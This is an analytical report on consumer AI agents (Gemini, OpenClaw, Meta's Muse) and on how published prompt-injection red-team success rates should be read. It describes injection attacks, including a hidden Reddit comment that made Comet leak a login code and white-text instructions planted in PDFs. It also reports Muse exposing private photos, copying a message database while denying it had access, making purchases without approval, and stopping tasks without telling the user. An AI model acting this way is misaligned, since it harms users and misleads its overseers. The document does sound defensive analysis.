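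Google's last limit is that Gemini fills the basket but the user places the order. This is a good moment to ask for approval, because the app already shows the items, price and address on one screen designed for customers to check. Users make one decision per task instead of approving every tap, so they are less likely to click through without reading.

Sources differ on whether Gemini always stops before completing a purchase. Android Authority wrote that Google does not let Gemini press the final "place order" or "pay" button. Google writes on its help page only that Gemini "may pause" for the user to finalise a transaction, and it lists an unauthorised purchase among the possible mistakes. Google's account is safer to rely on, since the company has no reason to invent a weakness in its own product.

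Even if Gemini always stops for approval at the final screen, some failures can still happen. A user in a hurry may approve a basket with the wrong quantity. Gemini might also send the driver a confusing message or change a saved address before that screen. Google says it *aims* to have Gemini ask before those steps too.

Google calls monitoring by the user the most important protection and holds users responsible for whatever Gemini does, including purchases. But Gemini keeps working in the background after the user closes the chat.

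Google later planned a wider release for summer 2026, starting with the latest Galaxy and Pixel phones. Google explained in *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* that it had spent months tuning the feature on food and ride apps so that every interaction "feels seamless". This tuning is a reason to expect fewer failed orders, but it is weaker evidence that the feature resists hidden instructions, which an attacker can write to look like a normal part of the app.

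### The Mac release

Gemini could work with local files on a Mac before it could operate the desktop. MacRumors' *Google Gemini Spark Comes to Mac With Local File Automation* (2026) reported the file feature on 1 July. In November, Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* announced that Gemini could also click, type and use menus in desktop applications and on websites.

Google again limited who could use the feature. According to TechRadar's *Google Gemini can now take control of your Mac*, users had to be at least 18, live in the United States and subscribe to a paid Google AI plan. They also needed a Mac with an Apple chip and macOS Sequoia 15.0 or later. The feature worked only in English. Plans started at $4.99 a month, so price was not much of a barrier.

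The user starts a task by typing "@Computer use" and describing what to do. Gemini works in what Google calls an isolated background window, with a live preview in the chat. This leaves the user's own screen and cursor free, so, as on the phone, Gemini and the user don't interfere with each other. But Gemini still works with the user's real files and installed programs, so a file it deletes in the background window is deleted from the Mac.

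Users choose which applications Gemini may access and can pause it at any time. Appleosophy's *Google’s Gemini App for Mac Can Now Control Desktop Apps*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Gemini pauses for logins, payments and sensitive actions. Logins and payments are fairly easy to recognise, but sensitive actions are harder, because overwriting a spreadsheet may be trivial or destroy a month's work, and the screen looks the same in both cases.

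Google warns that Gemini can permanently delete files or share them with third parties, although it should ask first, according to Infobae's *Gemini de Google ya puede manejar una Mac* (2026). Gemini can access only the folders the user connects. It makes temporary copies of the files it changes and deletes the copies after 24 hours or when the user starts another task, so a user who starts a second task before checking the first can lose the backup within minutes. Backups also cannot undo sharing, so Google advises against connecting folders that sync to a public cloud service.

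One of Google's examples illustrates the remaining risk. Gemini reads addresses and weights from PDF files and enters them in a shipping company's online form. A customer who supplied one of the PDFs could include an instruction in white text for Gemini to paste a passage from another document into the form's comments field. The folder limit prevents Gemini from reading most of the disk, but the other document may be in the same folder. The user could still catch the attack when approving the form, if Gemini treats submitting it as a key action and the user reads the comments. Google does not say in its announcement whether anything like Chrome's critic checks actions on the Mac.

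Gemini can also take on much longer jobs on the desktop than on the phone. *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that a task can include dozens of actions. Even if each action had a 99% chance of success, about one in three 40-action tasks would contain an error. Gemini will notice and correct some of those errors, and others will be harmless, but a person working in another window is less likely to see the rest.

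Google may loosen the folder limit. ITPro's *New Google Gemini setting could give AI tool broad access* described an unreleased setting that would let Gemini read, change or delete files anywhere on the Mac and control applications such as Mail and Messages without asking each time. Gemini would still ask before making purchases, creating accounts or accepting legal agreements. Google had not announced a release date and may never release the setting. If it does, a hidden instruction could get Gemini to read private messages and send them to someone else without the user's approval.

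Apple has planned its own controls for macOS 27.3. Infobae, citing MacRumors, reported that the Mac will warn users about apps' access to their data, let them restrict that access to particular apps and folders, and show when one app is controlling another. People who grant the permissions before the update will not have to grant them again, so the earliest users of desktop agents may never see the new permission request.

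In the same week as the Mac release, Google made a Gemini feature called Tasks more widely available. It can help users log in to websites, buy things and book appointments, according to UA.News' *Google lets Gemini control apps on Mac*. The Mac version, by contrast, stopped at logins and payments.

### Test results that Google has published

Google gave the most figures for its October 2025 model for programmers, and those in the announcement measured capability. The model led its competitors on three benchmarks of web and phone tasks. On one, Online-Mind2Web, it completed more than 70% of tasks with a delay of about 225 seconds, in a test run on the browser company Browserbase's systems. Completion rates are of little use for judging harm, and Google referred readers to a separate system card for details of the safety training.

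According to Parker, Google's automated red-teaming system for Chrome builds malicious websites in a sealed-off environment. It starts from attacks written by security researchers and uses language models to produce variations. The tests prioritise places where one attacker can reach many people, such as adverts and social media posts, and lasting harm, such as payments and stolen passwords. Engineers check the attack success rate after each change to catch any improvement in one place that weakens another.

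Parker did not publish that rate, although Anthropic and OpenAI had released figures for their own browser agents. Google offered outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches. Those researchers can find flaws the company missed, but their reports do not provide a rate because nobody counts the failed attacks.

The phone's help page lists mistakes Gemini may make, including tapping the wrong button, ordering without permission and reporting an unfinished task as finished, but does not give their frequency. The Mac announcement contains no test results either. For the phone, the most useful missing figure is the share of tasks in which Gemini places an order before the user approves it.

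## OpenClaw and Meta's Muse: an open release and a delayed one

OpenClaw and Muse both take requests by chat message, such as booking a flight or chasing a refund, and work through the user's email, files and the web until the task is finished. OpenClaw is open-source software that anyone could install, and it spread quickly in early 2026. Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, delayed it in April 2026 to make it more secure, and released it in the United States on 8 September.

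### OpenClaw: no stages and no recall

OpenClaw users usually run it on their own computers and connect it to their own accounts. They make the decisions that Google made for users of its phone preview, such as which apps the agent may enter and when it must stop and ask. OpenClaw had no waitlist, and no company could pause the release if something went wrong.

Some owners left their OpenClaw installations reachable from the open internet. If nothing checks who is sending messages to an exposed agent, it may take orders from a stranger. OpenClaw's developers can make the default settings safer in the next version, but only the owner can block outside access to an installation that is already exposed.

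Harmful add-ons also caused trouble. An add-on gives the agent a new skill and works with whatever access the agent already has. Because users install add-ons themselves, an attacker who writes one doesn't need to hide instructions in an email. A directory's operator can delete a harmful add-on, but installed copies keep working until users remove them.

OpenClaw also took unwanted actions when no attacker was involved. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted on X that an OpenClaw agent had deleted some of her data after she gave it access to her email, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. It is harder to say who should fix a mistake like that. The agent's developers can add a confirmation step before deletions, but part of the fault may lie in the language model, which comes from another company.

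OpenClaw's defenders argue that people run it on their own machines and take the risk themselves, and that its faults are found in public, where anyone can read the code and propose a fix. This argument has some merit. A careful owner can put the agent on a spare computer with a new email account, which isolates it better than most commercial assistants running on an everyday laptop. Outsiders can also check how OpenClaw works, whereas for months they had to rely on Microsoft's own account of the redesign of Recall.

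But criminals read public reports of faults too, and owners who installed OpenClaw in January and never updated it are the easiest targets. The argument from consent also doesn't apply to the other people whose messages are in an owner's inbox, because they never agreed to the risk.

### Five months of extra work

Meta's staff had been using Muse since early 2026 under the name Hatch. Tarek Sheasha, a vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) that the team had never before handed their inboxes and calendars to software and let it run unattended. This "didn't always work out as planned", he wrote.

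During the delay, Meta hired three founders and other team members from Virtue AI, a start-up that makes security tools for AI systems, as Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported in June. Meta also ran a private bug bounty for security researchers.

Meta first released Muse only to adults in the United States. It was free to use, with subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month for heavier use. Meta did not cap the number of users, unlike Anthropic, whose Chrome pilot had 1,000 places. The analysis firm Sensor Tower counted 2.5 million downloads in 13 days. By mid-November, Muse had been downloaded more than 10 million times, and Meta had opened it to adults in the UK.

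The delay lengthened the stage before the public release, but the release itself was hardly staged at all. A fault that affected one user in 10,000 might never have appeared among Meta's testers, but it would affect about 250 people in a group of 2.5 million.

### One computer per user, with a separate check on what leaves it

Sheasha's team designed Muse assuming that the agent might be under attack at any moment. Each user gets a virtual machine in Meta's cloud with its own browser and storage, and other users' agents should not be able to reach it. Muse keeps working on that machine after the user closes the app.

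Muse works in a sealed-off part of the machine, which Sheasha calls a cell, because it handles web pages and emails written by strangers. Passwords and the main safety programs are kept in the other part, so an attacker who takes complete control of the cell should still not be able to reach them. Separate models and classifiers check the language model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and other threats.

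The most important safety program is Sentinel, a second agent that controls Muse's access to the internet and to connected services. In Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the company promises that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. If a user asks Muse to answer a landlord's email, the process should run roughly like this:

1. Muse reads the email, drafts a reply and proposes to send it.
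2. Sentinel compares the proposal with the permissions the user has given. It can allow the action, block it or put it to the user.
3. If it asks, the user sees exactly what Muse is about to do. The question comes to the user directly and does not pass through Muse's language model, so hidden text in the landlord's email should not be able to reword it.
4. If sending requires a password, the system takes it from a secure store and uses it without showing it to the model.
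5. Muse adds the action to a record of everything it has done and plans to do, which the user can read.

For purchases, the payment service Link issues a card number that works once, so the shop never gets the real one.

Sentinel checks whether a permission covers an action, while the critic in Google's Chrome checks whether the action serves the user's goal. This should make Sentinel's decisions more predictable, but a permitted action can still be a mistake. If the user has allowed Muse to reply to the landlord, Sentinel may allow a reply that agrees to a higher rent.

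Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) states that Muse ignores password-reset links and one-time codes in a connected mailbox, so a hidden instruction to forward a password-reset email would probably fail. An attacker could ask for something else, such as the user's travel plans. If the user has let Muse read mail but not send it, Muse cannot email the plans, but it could still use its browser to enter them in a website form unless Sentinel or the user noticed.

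### Muse under Meta's own rule

About ten months before it released Muse, Meta published the Agents Rule of Two, which calls for reliable supervision of any agent that combines untrusted content, private data and the ability to act externally. Muse combines all three in almost any useful session. It reads emails from strangers, can hold years of someone's correspondence, and is meant to send and buy things. It also remembers what users tell it, so starting a new session does not fully reset it.

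Muse therefore satisfies the rule only if Sentinel and the user supervise it well. Users can remove some of the risk by connecting fewer services or making a connection read-only, but most people install a personal agent to do things for them, and each restriction limits what it can do.

Supervision fails if people approve by habit. Anthropic found that its users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and that they paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review, since a user who reads every request carefully will approve 99% of them if 99% are fine. The loss of attention is more worrying, because an attacker needs only one careless approval.

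Meta's executives told Axios that they knew about this problem. They responded by requiring approval for sensitive actions and letting lower-risk ones go ahead if the user had already authorised them. By November, purchases needed approval every time. For other tasks, users could let Muse take steps without asking and choose how long the permission lasted.

Whether pre-approving some kinds of request helps depends on how many of the bad requests are of the kinds that still need approval. Suppose Muse asks its user ten questions a day, and the user ought to refuse one in 500, or about seven a year. A user who reads half of the questions and approves the rest unread lets three or four bad requests through. Now suppose the user pre-approves eight of the ten kinds of request, which leaves two questions a day, and reads nine in ten of those. If bad requests are equally common among all ten kinds,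 about six of the seven now go through, nearly all because they were pre-approved. If five of the seven are of the two kinds that still need approval, only two or three go through.

Pre-approval therefore depends on Meta and the user being able to tell in advance which kinds of action are dangerous. Purchases are easy to classify, but messages are harder, because permission to reply to emails covers both confirming a dentist's appointment and disclosing a diagnosis. A standing permission also helps an attacker who gets the model to follow a malicious instruction, because the assistant can take any harmful action the permission covers without further approval until the permission expires.

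### What staff reported in launch week

Meta's employees were still writing internal posts about faults in the week of the release. Reuters saw the posts and reported mixed results in The Standard. One employee found Muse so useful for arranging a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia that it became "the third participant".

Others reported serious security flaws. In the worst example Reuters gives, someone asked Muse to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and the agent bypassed its guardrails and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. The request was harmless and nobody had attacked Muse, so the incident was an unintended action as well as a data exposure. Reuters does not explain which guardrail failed, so it is unclear whether Sentinel had a chance to stop the exposure.

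Another employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out fast. It stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, ignored some errors without reporting them and at times switched the monitoring off for no apparent reason. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, complained that Muse kept logging him out, sometimes several times within a few minutes.

These faults look minor beside the photos, but the silent ones matter because people are meant to leave the agent unattended. Confirmation prompts help only when the agent tries to do something. If it stops without warning, no prompt appears, and the user finds out only when the tickets are gone. A user who checked the record of Muse's actions might notice the gap.

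Meta did not respond when Reuters asked about the specific incidents.

### The "minimum bar"

Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, told Reuters that the extra work since April had allowed Muse to "cross the threshold" and reach the "minimum bar" for public release. He also said it was impossible to promise that there would never be a mistake.

Shah's statement implies that Muse fell short of Meta's standard in April and met it by September. Reuters reports neither a numerical threshold nor a list of tests for that standard. Sheasha says Meta hardened Muse through extensive use by staff, red-teaming with AI agents and the private bounty. From these methods, readers can learn how Meta looked for faults but not how many it was prepared to accept. A standard could require, for example, that fewer than one in 1,000 prompt injections succeeds, or that no test run ends in an unapproved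 purchase. An outsider could then ask whether the iCloud incident was compatible with it.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* assesses Muse Spark, the language model behind Muse, for chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity risks and loss of control. It finds the remaining risk acceptable when the model runs within Meta AI, the company's chatbot. The assessment concerns catastrophic risks in a different product, so it does not show whether Muse avoids ordinary mistakes such as booking the wrong hotel.

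Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported a flaw that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases at Meta. In a VM escape, someone breaks out of a virtual machine into the systems around it, which the separate machines are supposed to prevent. Meta deserves credit for fixing the flaw before launch. But finding such a basic failure of isolation so late, after five months of work on security, makes it more likely that others remained.

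### The bounty and the flaws that followed

On launch day Meta opened the bug bounty to everyone. It pays up to $300,000 for a valid report, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user. Google's top reward for serious breaches of its Chrome agent was $20,000. The two programs have different terms, and maximum rewards are a poor guide to what researchers usually receive, but Meta clearly wanted specialists to spend time testing Muse.

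By 25 September an outside researcher had used the bounty to report a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including the emails and files in it. Meta at first rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of its five severity levels, and added a clearer safety warning to Muse, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. The warning can help users decide what to connect, but it doesn't help those who connected everything in the first week.

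Four days earlier, Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who once worked for the US National Security Agency, had disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app. Malicious software already running on the Mac could steal the token that identifies the user to Meta's servers and use it to control the agent. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) describes how Wardle used a hijacked session to get the location of an iPhone linked to the same Muse. Someone who broke into the Mac could reach the phone as well, because the agent connected the two. Meta fixed the app within a day.

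Columbus also found that companies' security teams had no central way to see what Muse could access. An employee might connect a work mailbox to a personal Muse without the employer knowing.

Later, the security firm NebuSec showed in a contained test that it could bypass Muse's protections and read a user's conversations and stored passwords, as TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reported. Meta fixed the problems before NebuSec published them. There was no sign that criminals had used them, and the researchers did not reach any other user's machine.

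Central control lets Meta get fixes to users faster than OpenClaw can. Meta could repair the NebuSec flaws on its own servers, so every user had the fix at once, even those unaware of the problem. OpenClaw's developers can write a fix just as quickly, but owners have to install it. However, Muse's users depend on Meta to find or acknowledge a fault, and they cannot repair one themselves.

All of these were familiar software flaws, which an engineer can find and fix permanently. An agent that misreads a request or interprets its permissions too broadly is harder to correct, and most user complaints since the launch have been about these errors.

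### Messages nobody thought they had shared

Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine, tried Muse on an iPhone and on a Mac mini he keeps for testing agents. Muse suggested that he write an article about a subject he had been discussing with a colleague in Apple's Messages app. Aten had not given it permission to read his messages. When he asked, Muse answered that the Mac app could see incoming notifications but had no access to his chat history. Aten then found that Muse was copying the Mac's message database and had reached row 187,462, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*.

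Meta disputed Aten's account. David Singleton, who leads engineering for consumer products at Meta Superintelligence Labs, replied in posts that Tom's Hardware took as blaming Aten. It remained unclear how Muse got into the database. Aten insisted that he had not granted it full disk access, which the Mac should require for that.

Meta's November advice to users includes asking Muse what it has access to. If Aten is right, Muse's answer to that question was false. A language model is no more reliable about its own permissions than about anything else, so the settings of the phone or computer are a better place to check.

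In November Reuters reported a similar complaint from inside Meta. Muse had reminded an employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she had never knowingly connected to Muse. A colleague replied that Muse read notifications on Android phones by default. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!* describes how Reuters, with staff from Signal and the research institute AI Now, then tested whether Muse could read Signal messages on several devices. On Android, Muse read them through notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and the accessibility tools that Apple provides for people with disabilities. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

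Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts said Muse could reach other apps only through permissions that people had explicitly granted. Both sides may be right, because a user who lets Muse operate a Mac also lets it see whatever the Mac displays, and may never have thought of that as permission to read a sister's messages. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* points out that Signal's encryption was intact throughout. That encryption protects messages as they travel between devices, but not once the recipient's device displays them.

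Signal had faced this problem before with Recall, and responded by blocking screenshots of its Windows app. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, called Meta's approach "technologically reckless". She now wants a standard way for any app to mark itself off-limits to AI agents, with Apple and Google enforcing the mark. This would also protect people who write to Muse users, because they have no settings of their own to change.

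Sentinel was not designed for this kind of exposure. It checks what leaves the virtual machine, but these messages were entering it, going from the user's phone or laptop to a computer that Meta owns.

### Other people's bank balances, or invented ones

Reuters based its November report on more than two dozen internal posts about things Muse had done without being asked. Muse added two bank balances to one employee's usual messages about tides and fishing weather. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that the figures belonged to someone else. Others received messages about childcare requests they had not made and orders they had not placed.

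Roberts called these "isolated incidents" and attributed many of the apparent mix-ups to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. He said Meta had already dealt with the problem. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real.

Both explanations are possible. Separate virtual machines make a mix-up less likely but do not exclude one, because Muse, according to Sheasha, sends some data out of the machine for the language model to process. Invented figures would fit what is known about such models, and would mean that no one's private data had been exposed. The person who receives the figures cannot tell whether they are invented or belong to someone else. Meta could in principle find out by tracing where the text came from, and a published account of even one such case would be more useful than the word "isolated". A member of the Muse team had described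 a similar report in late September as a glitch resolved the same day, but the message about the bank balances came in November.

Some incidents cost money, whatever their cause. Muse made up the prices of products people had bought through it. One employee said it booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, although Meta tells users that every purchase needs their approval. One tester said it signed his dog up for insurance at $888 a month instead of $200, according to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*, which cites Ars Technica. Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does.

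Meta added that its employees use different versions of Muse from the public, partly to try out features that nobody else has, so the posts may not represent what ordinary users experience. The posts also come largely from a group set up for reporting problems, and nobody outside Meta knows how many employees use Muse without trouble. Two dozen complaints would be alarming among 500 users but much less so among 50,000. The failure of an approval step in a staff version is still worth explaining, because Meta uses staff versions to try out what the public gets later.

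### The encrypted version

SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reported that Meta's policy forbids employees to look inside users' virtual machines, but that Singleton acknowledged the company technically could. At the launch, Meta promised a second version, Muse Confidential VM, for later in 2026, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds.

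The promised version of Muse does not seem to have appeared by early December. Blaze Media's *This cute new personal assistant can help run your life* (2026) still described it as a plan on 5 October, and Meta did not mention it when it brought Muse to the UK in November. Meta had until the end of the year to keep its promise, but millions of people had already connected their accounts to the version that Meta can open.

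The encryption would keep out Meta's staff, anyone who broke into Meta's systems, and anyone with a court order for the data. It would not stop Muse from reading a Signal notification or following a hidden instruction, because the agent has to read the data to work with it. It could also make some faults harder to trace. If another user reported seeing a stranger's bank balance, Meta could no longer inspect the machine to find out where the number came from, and would need that user to hand over the records.

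## Tests with an attacker: what the success rates show

In July 2025 security researchers at Brave, which makes a web browser, found that an attacker could use one Reddit comment to take over the Perplexity account of someone using Comet. Comet is a rival browser made by Perplexity, an AI search company, and has a built-in assistant that reads pages and acts on them. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a demonstration in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page where one comment contained hidden instructions. Comet followed the instructions without any further action from the user. It looked up the user's email address, requested a login code for their Perplexity account, read the code in their Gmail and posted the address and code in a reply to the comment.

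Comet passed the page's text to its language model without separating it from the user's request. The assistant could use every account the user was signed in to, so a similar comment might have given an attacker access to the user's bank account or an employer's systems.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity made a first fix within two days, and Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. A later fix seemed to work, so Brave published its findings on 20 August, but further tests showed that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack. In October Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) reported that Comet could also be attacked through text in a screenshot that a person would not notice, and that a browser called Fellou had a related flaw. Willison could not tell from Brave's post whether either company had fixed its flaw, and wrote that he remained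 "deeply skeptical" of browser agents as a category.

Before release, Perplexity missed a flaw that a tester could have found by hiding an instruction in a comment and asking for a summary. Fixing such a flaw seems harder, since Perplexity's fixes were incomplete. A developer can easily check that a fix stops the reported attack, but the next attacker will word the instruction differently.

Brave had a commercial interest in Comet's faults because it was building a competing assistant, though Perplexity acknowledged this one. Brave recommended that a browser keep page text separate from the user's request, check each proposed action against that request, and ask before sending an email. It also recommended separating agent mode from ordinary browsing, since an assistant summarising a page doesn't need to open the user's mail. Google's critic for Chrome, announced that December, checks proposed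 actions against the user's request. Sahib claims in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas.

### Where the attacks come from

The simplest test uses a fixed set of attacks. Testers write or collect them, run each one against the assistant and count the successes. They can run the same set on the next model, which makes progress easy to measure. But a developer can train a model to resist the attacks in the set, and criminals can invent others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 warns that fixed sets can therefore create a false sense of security.

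An adaptive attacker revises its attack after seeing how the model responds. Anthropic uses one called Shade, from the security company Gray Swan. Shade combines automated search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers. In the tests described below, it gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, which is usually much higher.

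Testers can also hold a public competition. Gray Swan runs an online arena in which thousands of skilled red-teamers attack leading models. It selected attacks that had worked on several models and used them to build the Agent Red Teaming benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The attacks are meant to make a model reveal confidential information, pursue a competing goal, produce prohibited content or take a forbidden action such as an unauthorised payment.

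A competition draws on far more people than a developer could hire, but the resulting benchmark is again a fixed set. Gray Swan kept the scenarios secret from Anthropic, which makes it harder to train a model for the test. However, Opus 4.6 was easier to fool when it reasoned at length before acting (21.7% within 100 attempts, against 14.8% without the extra reasoning), and Anthropic could not look at the scenarios to find out why.

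### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. Attackers succeeded at least once 33.6% of the time when given ten attempts and 63% of the time when given 100.

If the attempts were independent, the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* would give about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rate is slightly lower at ten attempts but far lower at 100. Many of the later attempts must therefore have targeted scenarios where attacks kept failing.

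A simple model fits these numbers closely. In this model, each attempt has about a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios, and the attacks never succeed in the other 37%.

| Attempts | Measured | If all attempts were independent | If only 63% of scenarios can be broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The real scenarios probably vary more gradually in difficulty, and "can never break" applies only to the attacks in the set. But the model shows that an average can mislead. An attacker has a better than even chance of success after ten attempts in the weak scenarios and is almost certain to succeed within 100, while repeating the same attacks in the strong scenarios achieves nothing. A user would therefore want to know which kinds of task are weak, and a developer could block those tasks or require confirmation for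 them.

The Decoder presented these as prompt-injection figures, but they probably come from a combined chart that also included jailbreaks and attacks typed directly by the user. For instructions hidden in outside content alone, Anthropic later reported an attack success rate of 16.5% within 100 attempts against Opus 4.5, after working with Gray Swan to correct grading errors in the benchmark. This lower figure is the relevant one for an assistant that reads strangers' emails.

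### A perfect score on the desktop, and a better attacker

In November 2025, Opus 4.5 resisted all of Shade's attacks in Anthropic's test of desktop control, even without added safeguards. It was using extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before acting. Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy and worked with Gray Swan on a stronger attacker. The table shows results for models with extended thinking and no added safeguards.

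| Published | Attacker | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Original Shade | Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| February 2026 | Stronger Shade | Opus 4.5 | 28.0% | 78.6% |
| February 2026 | Stronger Shade | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| July 2026 | Shade | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 50% |
| July 2026 | Shade | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 7.1% |

The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 0% to 78.6% in less than three months, and only the attacker had changed. The first result was accurate for the attacks in that test, but it was a very poor measure of the model's general resistance.

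The February figures are also relevant to the release of desktop control for Claude subscribers less than seven weeks later. With Anthropic's safeguards switched on, 9.7% of attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once within 200 attempts in 57.1% of the scenarios. Customers could find these figures in the model's system card, but the release announcement gave none. The safeguards may have improved before the release.

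Anthropic argues that real attacks would succeed less often because Shade's operators had tuned it against Claude, the scenarios were simple, and the model always came across the malicious text. That seems right for everyday use by ordinary users. The percentages also come from very few scenarios. They correspond to 8 and 11 out of 14, the number of scenarios used in July, and the 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 14 runs from about 29% to 82%.

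Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 shows a large improvement in the July results. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in seven of 14 scenarios and against Opus 5 in one, and these figures are comparable because they come from the same test. The last four rows are probably comparable too, since Anthropic said in February that it would use the stronger attacker from then on, though it may have adjusted the test.

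All of the successful attacks on Opus 5 were in that one scenario. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of the 14 scenarios, and the overall success rate of 0.54% is about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts. The success rate in that scenario was therefore about 7.5%.

Safeguards helped only modestly on the desktop. Anthropic's probes, which inspect incoming content for hidden instructions before the model acts on it, cut the attacker's success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%. The attacker still succeeded in eight scenarios, compared with seven without the probes, though that difference could easily be chance. Opus 5 still failed in one scenario with the probes on.

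### Three browser tests in nine months

Anthropic also changed its browser test twice after November 2025, when the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 was 1.4%. By February 2026 the test had 389 scenarios, with ten attempts at each instead of 100. With extended thinking and no safeguards, the success rate on this version was 6.40% for Opus 4.5 and 0.29% for Opus 4.6.

The test used for Opus 4.8 in May was much harder. Professional red-teamers supplied the attacks, and Anthropic kept the 129 test environments out of the model's training. VentureBeat (2026) reported that 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 before safeguards and 0.5% after, both with extended thinking. Before safeguards, 50.7% succeeded against the older Sonnet 4.6. The difference between February's 0.29% and May's 31.5% does not show that Claude became easier to fool, because the two tests used different attacks.

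In July Anthropic ran Opus 5 through 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, using its Cowork product.

| Model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

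The probes check incoming content, and auto mode adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions before they are carried out. With both running, no attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded, compared with nearly a third without safeguards. So in a browser, the safeguards matter more than the choice of model.

One of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, a rate of 0.08%. This is probably the basis for the "below 0.08%" that Anthropic gives on its help page for the Chrome extension. The rate is imprecise, because one more success would have doubled it. It also differs from the 0.5% that VentureBeat reported for the same model, presumably because the safeguards differed.

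Cowork always runs the probes, even when auto mode is off, but Anthropic's browser test did not include probes without auto mode. Cowork users with auto mode off fall between the two conditions tested, so with Opus 5 they probably face an attack success rate between zero and 3.7%.

Stricter safeguards are not always better, because they also interrupt harmless work. When Anthropic replaced its browser safeguards in February, attackers succeeded in three of 389 scenarios with Opus 4.6, up from one with the old safeguards. But the new version raised false alarms 15 times less often in everyday use, which may well justify the extra successful attacks.

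### Which figures can be compared

Two attack success rates are comparable when the same attacker had the same number of attempts in the same scenarios, with the same safeguards on or off. Figures in the same table of a system card usually meet these conditions. Opus 4.5 can be compared with Opus 4.6 in the February tests, and Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 in the July ones.

Figures from different cards usually cannot be compared. The 11.2% from the Chrome pilot, the 1.4% from November 2025 and the zero from July 2026 came from three different tests. The later tests seem at least as hard, so the lower figures suggest progress, but they do not show how much.

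Newer models do not always resist attacks better than older ones. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 against hidden instructions in coding tasks. A product that switches automatically to the newest model could therefore have become less safe after the upgrade.

### Twenty-eight new scenarios

By mid-2026, Claude models scored so well on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark that it no longer distinguished between them, and Anthropic stopped reporting it. Anthropic replaced it with the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Anthropic and other developers.

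It builds on an earlier Gray Swan competition and adds 28 new scenarios involving coding, screen control and other tools. Participants looked for hidden instructions that would cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. The organisers removed duplicate entries and kept 1,130 attacks that worked across several models.

An attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The lowest rate for another company's model was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, almost the same as for GPT-5.5, and the rates for the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, were 30.4% and 43.9%. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

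The clustering seen with Opus 4.5 appears here too. If attempts were independent, a 3.1% success rate per attempt would rise to about 38% after 15 attempts, nearly twice the measured 20.0%.

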